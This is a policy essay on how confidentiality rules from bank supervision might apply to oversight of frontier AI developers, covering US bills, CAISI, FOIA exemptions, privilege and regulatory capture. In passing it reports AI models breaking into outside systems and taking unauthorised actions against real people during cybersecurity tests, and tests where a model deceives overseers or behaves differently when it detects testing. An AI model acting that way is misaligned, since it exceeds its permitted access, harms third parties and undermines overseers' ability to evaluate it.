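Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Article 78 does not stop a developer from discussing its own information. It also does not settle whether a developer that hands over legal advice to authorities can still withhold that advice from someone who sues.

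UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. Because it is part of a government department, it must answer requests under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 unless an exemption applies, such as those covering information supplied in confidence and commercial interests.

### Proposals for bank-style supervision

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills models his proposed regulation on banking. He defines supervision as wide access to a company's information combined with discretion to act on it. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and observe meetings, which would let them learn about new capabilities before the public did. They might begin by spreading good safety practices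 between labs, and later delay a release or revoke a license if they found a serious risk.

Wills favors this approach because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The abstract of the full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, limits the argument to cases where no other form of regulation would work.

Wills expects companies to be candid because cooperation can earn them lighter oversight, whereas bank regulators emphasise secrecy as the reason for candour. His summary treats confidentiality mainly as preventing leaks and cyberattacks. Lighter oversight would not help a lab whose disclosures reached an opponent in a lawsuit, so his incentive would work better alongside a non-waiver statute.

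*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a dedicated team to examine each developer's safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's standing supervision of the largest banks. Separate government teams would test the models. The plan would cover developers that had trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

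ARI also wants confidential quarterly filings on how far each lab has automated its own AI research. Each filing would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that people checked. If automation changed materially between filings, the lab would have four business days to report it. The government would publish an annual report of combined results, and labs would publish summaries of the part of their filings that covers safety, evaluation and oversight.

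The plan relies on FOIA exemptions to protect trade secrets and proprietary information in these filings. It does not propose exempting the filings as a whole, so a figure showing that human review had fallen might not be protected. ARI promises that the government would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone. But it would not give developers immunity from liability under state law, and it proposes no rule on privilege. A developer could therefore file an honest report without penalty and later have to produce it in a private lawsuit.

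Thomas prefers a private regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Frontier developers would have to join, and the regulator's staff would audit their work, from selecting training data to monitoring after release. A government agency built from part of CAISI would supervise the regulator. Thomas argues that a private body could pay an expert engineer about $1 million a year, which Congress would not allow for civil servants.

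Thomas's design would need its own confidentiality rules, which he does not set out. FOIA does not apply to a private body such as FINRA, but it would apply to records that the body passed to its government supervisor. A developer that shared a lawyer's memo with the private body could also waive privilege. Developers would lend employees to the committees that draft the body's rules, so the body would have to keep one developer's examination findings away from staff who would later return to a competitor.

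### The bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, would assign much of an examiner's work to private firms. The Commerce Department would license these firms, called independent verification organizations. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The firm would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would report its findings to the department and the developer at least every six months.

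Unlike a bank, the developer would then have to publish the examiner's findings. It would have 30 days to release a summary and a copy of the report, redacted only as far as reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It would have to describe and justify the redactions. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review any that seemed too broad.

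The July text exempts from FOIA the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the department receives under the section on independent verification. But a statute enacted since 2009 must cite section 552(b)(3) to qualify for FOIA's exemption for records that another law protects. The bill cites section 552 without specifying the paragraph, so a requester could argue that the exemption fails.

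The exemption also does not cover the reports that developers would send the department under a different section, including reports of critical safety incidents, due within 72 hours, and regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. The bill calls the reporting channels confidential and limits access to staff who need to know, but the department would probably have to rely on Exemption 4 to withhold the reports if someone requested them. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the reports, and the bill does not exempt their copies from state public-records laws.

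The bill would also bar states from imposing new AI incident reporting requirements on developers. If courts decided that this displaced SB 53's reporting rules, developers would lose California's explicit public-records exemption and have to report under a federal rule that has no such exemption. The July text has no non-waiver clause and creates no privilege for the verification firms' opinions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

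Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, has since revised the bill. In early December 2026, Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. That bill would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

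The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI labs. They could come across legal advice and unfinished analysis that a lab would never choose to submit, which would make protection against waiver of privilege more important.

A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems develop their successors autonomously, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. That would give CAISI a reason to seek some of labs' most commercially sensitive information.

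### What a copy of the banking rules would require

Wills, ARI and Thomas all borrow from financial supervision, and the July FRONTIER Act creates something close to an examination. None of them copies the rules on CSI. A faithful copy would need a statute with six parts:

- A named agency and a defined process. Section 1828(x) did not cover the consumer finance bureau until Congress added it. Congress has good reason to define CAISI by its functions as well as its name, since the government renamed it in 2025 and Thomas would split it in two.
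- A FOIA exemption for the agency's own findings as well as the developer's submissions. It should cite section 552(b)(3) and cover copies that state officials hold.
- A non-waiver clause modelled on section 1828(x).
- A privilege for examiners' opinions. Unless Congress wrote it into law, state privilege law could defeat it in lawsuits under state law, as happened to bank regulators in Kentucky. Congress would also have to decide whether the privilege covered facts and whether a litigant could overcome it by showing good cause.
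- Limits on onward sharing. The agency would need rules for passing information to prosecutors, intelligence agencies, contractors and foreign partners such as UK AISI. The developer would need rules for its auditors, cloud providers and investors.
- A rule on what the developer may publish. The banking rule would forbid a lab to reveal an examiner's criticism but leave it free to publish its own test results. It would conflict with the FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish assessment reports.

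Congress could adopt some of these parts without the others. A non-waiver clause for CAISI, for example, would work under the current voluntary agreements and would not require examiners.

### The cybersecurity alternative

Congress has already combined several of these protections for companies that are not supervised the way banks are. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share technical signs of cyberattacks, and defenses against them, with one another and with the government. A company that gives this information to the federal government under the act does not waive any privilege or trade-secret protection. The act exempts the information from state and local disclosure laws and from FOIA, citing the correct FOIA paragraph. It also protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules.

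In return, the act lets officials use the information only for cybersecurity and a few other listed purposes, such as responding to a specific threat of death or serious injury. They generally may not use it to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. This restriction would suit voluntary reports to CAISI, because it would address a lab's fear that the Commerce Department might act against it, but not bank-style supervision, where examiners must be able to act on what they learn.

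The act would cover only part of what labs know about safety. A warning that hackers were trying to steal a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could qualify as a sign of a cyberattack, but a finding that the model behaves differently when it detects a test probably would not. Congress would have to define a new category of AI safety information, and a broad definition would let labs shield more of their conduct from regulators.

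Congress also gave the 2015 act an expiry date, and lawmakers have struggled to agree on a long-term renewal. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan included an extension in a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, Roll Call reports. The draft would also have required confidential channels for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

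That month Representative Bob Latta proposed exempting companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain AI security risks in good faith and solely for security purposes (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). One lab could then warn another about a dangerous flaw without first checking whether competition law allowed it.

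## Where the banking model does not fit AI developers

The case for giving AI developers bank-style confidentiality assumes that firms tell a regulator more when they trust it to keep the information private, that this candour improves oversight, and that the improvement outweighs the drawbacks of secrecy. Even for banks, there is little evidence that confidentiality produces candour. AI developers differ from banks in ways that weaken all three assumptions.

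### Does confidentiality make banks candid?

In *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, the economists Prescott and Slivinski (2009) accept that publishing the results of bank examinations may help the market, but warn that publishing routine annual examinations could make it harder for supervisors to collect information.

Researchers have little data for directly comparing what banks reveal when they expect secrecy with what they reveal when they expect publication, because almost all US bank examinations are confidential. Tahyar (2025, *Statement of Margaret E. Tahyar*) told a House subcommittee that outsiders cannot check or replicate studies that use confidential supervisory information (CSI), and that there are no overall studies of whether supervision works. She is a lawyer who represents banks, but she testified in a personal capacity.

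The best recent data are about access to information rather than secrecy. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. The researchers predicted each company's rating from its earlier ratings, its accounts and market data, then treated the gap between the predicted and actual rating as the examiner's own contribution. The gap was larger for on-site examinations than off-site ones by about 12% of the average gap, and most of that difference came from companies without publicly traded shares. Examiners based more than 50 miles away gave ratings closer to the prediction.

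The ratings also affected what banks did. When a company received a rating one grade tougher than predicted, its assets fell by 5.9% and its capital ratios rose. This supports the premise that private information improves oversight. But all the ratings were confidential, so the study cannot show whether confidentiality helped examiners get the information.

Columbia law professor Kathryn Judge described a New York Fed finding about failed banks at a conference recorded in Brookings' *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025). In the five years before a bank fails, half of the decline in its reported capital comes from corrections to its accounts immediately after examiners visit. The banks made these corrections only after the visits, even though they already had confidentiality.

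The remaining evidence is the experience of people involved in supervision. Tahyar, who criticises much of the secrecy, says banks and supervisors both value being able to talk in confidence. That deserves some weight, but it does not show how much secrecy they need to speak candidly.

### Confidentiality without the power to examine

Bank examiners can demand records and answers, and a bank that refuses risks losing its charter and deposit insurance. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depends on the consent of AI labs. A promise of confidentiality would give a lab one less reason to refuse, but the lab could still leave out its worst test results, and CAISI might never learn that they existed.

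A promise of confidentiality might persuade an AI lab to agree to a voluntary review, but it doesn't explain why the lab would volunteer the result most likely to delay its product. Confidentiality arguably still matters more for voluntary disclosure, because a lab can stop sending documents, while a bank that dislikes publicity must still answer its examiner. The White House seems to have accepted this argument when it drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the framework was meant to set out confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

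Too much secrecy can also discourage labs from taking part. The White House decided not to publish the framework, and Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would know too little about the framework to volunteer for review.

The government can put pressure on labs in other ways, as the Commerce Department did with its export controls on Anthropic. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement for the nonprofit Protect Democracy, recounts that the public lost access to the company's most advanced models worldwide within ninety minutes. Such an order can take a model off the market, but it doesn't give anyone the right to read the lab's test results or interview its staff. Confidentiality also wouldn't make a lab less afraid of receiving one.

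### Bank runs, stolen weights and dangerous methods

Bank regulators also defend secrecy as a way to prevent runs. An AI lab faces no close equivalent, because it holds no deposits that customers can all withdraw at once. A lab that depends on new investment could argue that a bad report would cut off the money it needs to fix the problem. Companies in many industries could say the same, but securities law often requires listed companies to disclose important bad news.

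Tahyar argues that even for banks, secrecy has spread far beyond its original purpose, which was to prevent runs before deposit insurance existed. Secrecy also does not always prevent runs. Depositors fled Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 after the bank announced a loss on selling securities, while its examiners' criticisms were still secret.

Labs have good reasons to keep some information private. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run it without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone else do the same. But these dangers come mainly from technical details, whereas disclosing an examiner's conclusion can be enough to start a bank run. The limits on disclosure should therefore differ.

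| Information | Main danger of disclosure | What a regulator could still publish | When secrecy could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| An examiner's view that a bank is weak | Depositors withdraw their money | Very little while the bank is fragile | After the bank recovers or closes |
| Gaps in a lab's protection of its model weights | Thieves exploit the gaps | The general result of the security review, if necessary after a delay | After the lab has fixed them |
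| The steps by which a model gave dangerous help | Other people repeat the steps | That the model has the capability, and how well safeguards block it | Perhaps never |
| Tests in which a model deceived its overseers | Mostly embarrassment and lost business | The finding and most of the method | Soon after the lab has had time to respond |

A copy of the CSI rules would treat all of this information alike. It would be too strict for the deception tests. It could also be too lenient for the weapons research if it included a 25-year limit like the one the bank regulators proposed in 2026.

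### When other labs have the same flaw

In August 2026 Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an outside company, Irregular, had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular said Anthropic had disclosed the same type of error the week before. Other labs could read both announcements and check their own tests.

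Suppose Congress had copied the Federal Reserve's rule on confidential supervisory information, and a CAISI examiner found an error in one lab's tests and described it in a letter. The lab could fix its own tests and tell its testing contractor, if the contractor agreed in writing to use the information only for its work for that lab. Neither could pass the examiner's finding on to a rival without CAISI's permission. The lab could publish its own report if it had already found the error itself, but if it had learned of the error from the examiner, even a plain description might count as information derived from supervision.

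CAISI could warn the other labs itself, and might notice a shared flaw before any of them did. Bank regulators already compare firms through horizontal reviews, which Tahyar says are supposed to give banks feedback on best practice. A warning could leave out the name of the lab where the examiner found the problem, although the others might guess it because there are so few frontier developers. Delay is the larger problem, because rivals could keep running the faulty test while CAISI decided what to say. An exception to the confidentiality rules could let a lab describe a hazard to anyone at risk, as long as it told CAISI and did not quote the examiner.

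A ban on disclosure would also affect whistleblowers. Federal law protects bank employees from retaliation if they report possible violations to a bank regulator or the Attorney General. This protection is little help to an employee who wants to report that the regulator knew about a danger and did nothing. Tahyar testified that a bank cannot tell even a congressional committee about supervisory actions without a serious threat of criminal charges. She thinks the vague definition of CSI almost certainly deters some constitutionally protected speech.

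The legal basis for threatening bankers over disclosure is weaker than it looks. Tahyar pointed out in *Are Banking Regulators Special* (Banking Perspectives, 2018) that a criminal statute forbids examiners to disclose examination results, but no federal statute explicitly forbids anyone else to. The regulators rely instead on their claim to own the reports.

An AI law modeled on bank confidentiality rules could conflict with California's SB 53 unless it exempts reports to Congress, inspectors general and law enforcement. SB 53 protects some AI lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or federal authorities.

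### Silicon Valley Bank and the regulator's own mistakes

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open safety and soundness findings from its supervisors, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). That count excludes four consumer-protection issues. The supervision chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review lists six open findings from November 2021 on liquidity, the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, but only one on how the bank modelled interest-rate risk, a main cause of the failure. Supervisors opened that one less than four months before the bank closed.

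The case casts some doubt on the premise that candour produces better oversight. Examiners had missed part of the danger, but they knew enough to have acted sooner. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 staff told the bank to expect an agreement on fixing its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve Board rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision programs "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022. Outsiders could not compare those ratings with the growing list of problems at the bank.

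The public learned all this only after the bank had failed, when the Board released more than two dozen confidential documents about it. The Board explained in the preface to the Federal Reserve review that the events were exceptional and release was in the public interest. However, the Board was the agency under criticism, and it chose what to release. In defense of the CSI rules, publishing the findings earlier might have started the run earlier. But supervisors may make similar mistakes at banks that survive, and the public is much less likely to find out about those.

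Routinely publishing ratings might not make examiners act faster. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors’ Examination Ratings* (2024) argues for publication but also reports that examiners often delay downgrades for several quarters because they fear being wrong. Publication could increase that fear, because a mistaken downgrade might then cause a run.

Tahyar's more cautious remedy is to release examination reports that are at least 35 years old, starting with those from the early twentieth century. She also wants regulators to publish more detailed combined data. Outsiders can now see, for example, that banks filed only 50 appeals from 111,516 Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examinations between 2007 and 2020, but they cannot tell whether banks agreed with their examiners or were afraid to object. The historian Peter Conti-Brown argues in Brookings' *The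 curse of confidential supervisory information* that opening the records would help the country avoid repeating costly mistakes.

For AI, a delay of 25 or 35 years would be far too long. Labs replace their models within a year or two, so a report that old would come too late to correct a regulator's methods. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has shown that a government tester can disclose problems in its testing much sooner. Nolan reports that it disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models took against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. It said it had given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards. UK AISI published this account even though it relies on labs' cooperation, as CAISI does.

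### The unpublished federal framework

An AI regulator can conceal a lot without any CSI rules, as the White House's review framework shows. Officials said they had finished it by August 1, 2026, two months after President Trump's order. Nolan reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined.

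Protect Democracy requested the White House AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right separately urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

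The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September but then declined to produce key documents. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records included the seven-page framework, a draft executive order, and 28 messages to labs about "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before release.

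To withhold the framework itself, the government cited national security, its internal deliberations and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but El-Mallawany said in a declaration that officials had reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons by November 6.

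The best argument for withholding the framework, given by The Next Web, is that publishing it would show sophisticated adversaries what the government does and does not check. That could justify hiding particular test questions, but it is a poor reason to hide the legal authority for the reviews. Banking offers no precedent for this much secrecy, since bank regulators publish their examination manuals and rating scales while keeping each bank's results confidential.

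### The regulator as a target

A regulator that collects sensitive information from many firms is an attractive target for hackers. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) disclosed a breach of its email system. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) says the intruders gained access to highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks the OCC supervises. *For Examiner Eyes Only*, by SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, says this breach and a 2024 incident at the Treasury Department prompted new rules on sharing data.

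Under the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (July 2026), a bank can now identify material it considers highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed results of simulated attacks or technical descriptions of security weaknesses. Examiners may then agree to read it at the bank, view it on the bank's own systems or accept a redacted copy. They can still take the material if they decide they need it for their records. The agencies' 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only once they have good reason to believe it happened and know which banks it affected.

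SIFMA's framework *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) recommends that firms identify sensitive data and keep control of access to it. Firms could show the data to examiners by screen-sharing, through software the firm hosts, or in person. SIFMA argues that once a firm sends a file to a regulator, it can no longer see who copies the file or passes it on.

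This part of the banking model suits AI well. CAISI could test a model on the lab's own computers and read the most dangerous results there, without holding the weights. But the lab would control the evidence. It could watch what examiners looked at, and CAISI might have no copy if the lab later changed a file or disputed what it said. FOIA requesters would also have less to ask for, because the law covers records that an agency has, not everything its staff have read. Requiring labs to preserve whatever examiners had seen would solve part of the problem.

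### Private contact and capture

Capture occurs when a regulator begins to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Supervision carries this risk because examiners work closely with a firm's staff and settle most disagreements in private. At the Brookings conference, Conti-Brown recalled that a whistleblower at the New York Fed had revealed to the public "quite cozy" discussions with Goldman Sachs about supervisory risk.

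Examiners can't avoid the problem simply by working from farther away, because Beyhaghi and colleagues found signs that examiners learn more when they work on site or nearby. They also found that when a company received a better rating than the study's model predicted, more of its loans later went bad. This is a reason to worry about leniency. If examiners had been lenient because they knew something reassuring, one would expect the loans to have done at least as well as predicted.

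The risk of regulatory capture may be greater with AI than with banks. The OCC supervised thousands of banks in the early 1990s and didn't need the goodwill of any one of them. CAISI deals with a handful of frontier developers, any of which can stop cooperating. Axios reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the federal framework before it was completed, although an official said the administration was talking to many more companies. Nolan found smaller and open-source labs worried that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

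Regulators need advice from the companies that know the technology best, and some of those conversations have to be private. An AI regulator could still publish its criteria and a list of the companies it consulted, and have a second team review each examiner's conclusions. Finding independent reviewers would be hard, because many people qualified to examine a frontier model have worked at an AI lab or may want to.
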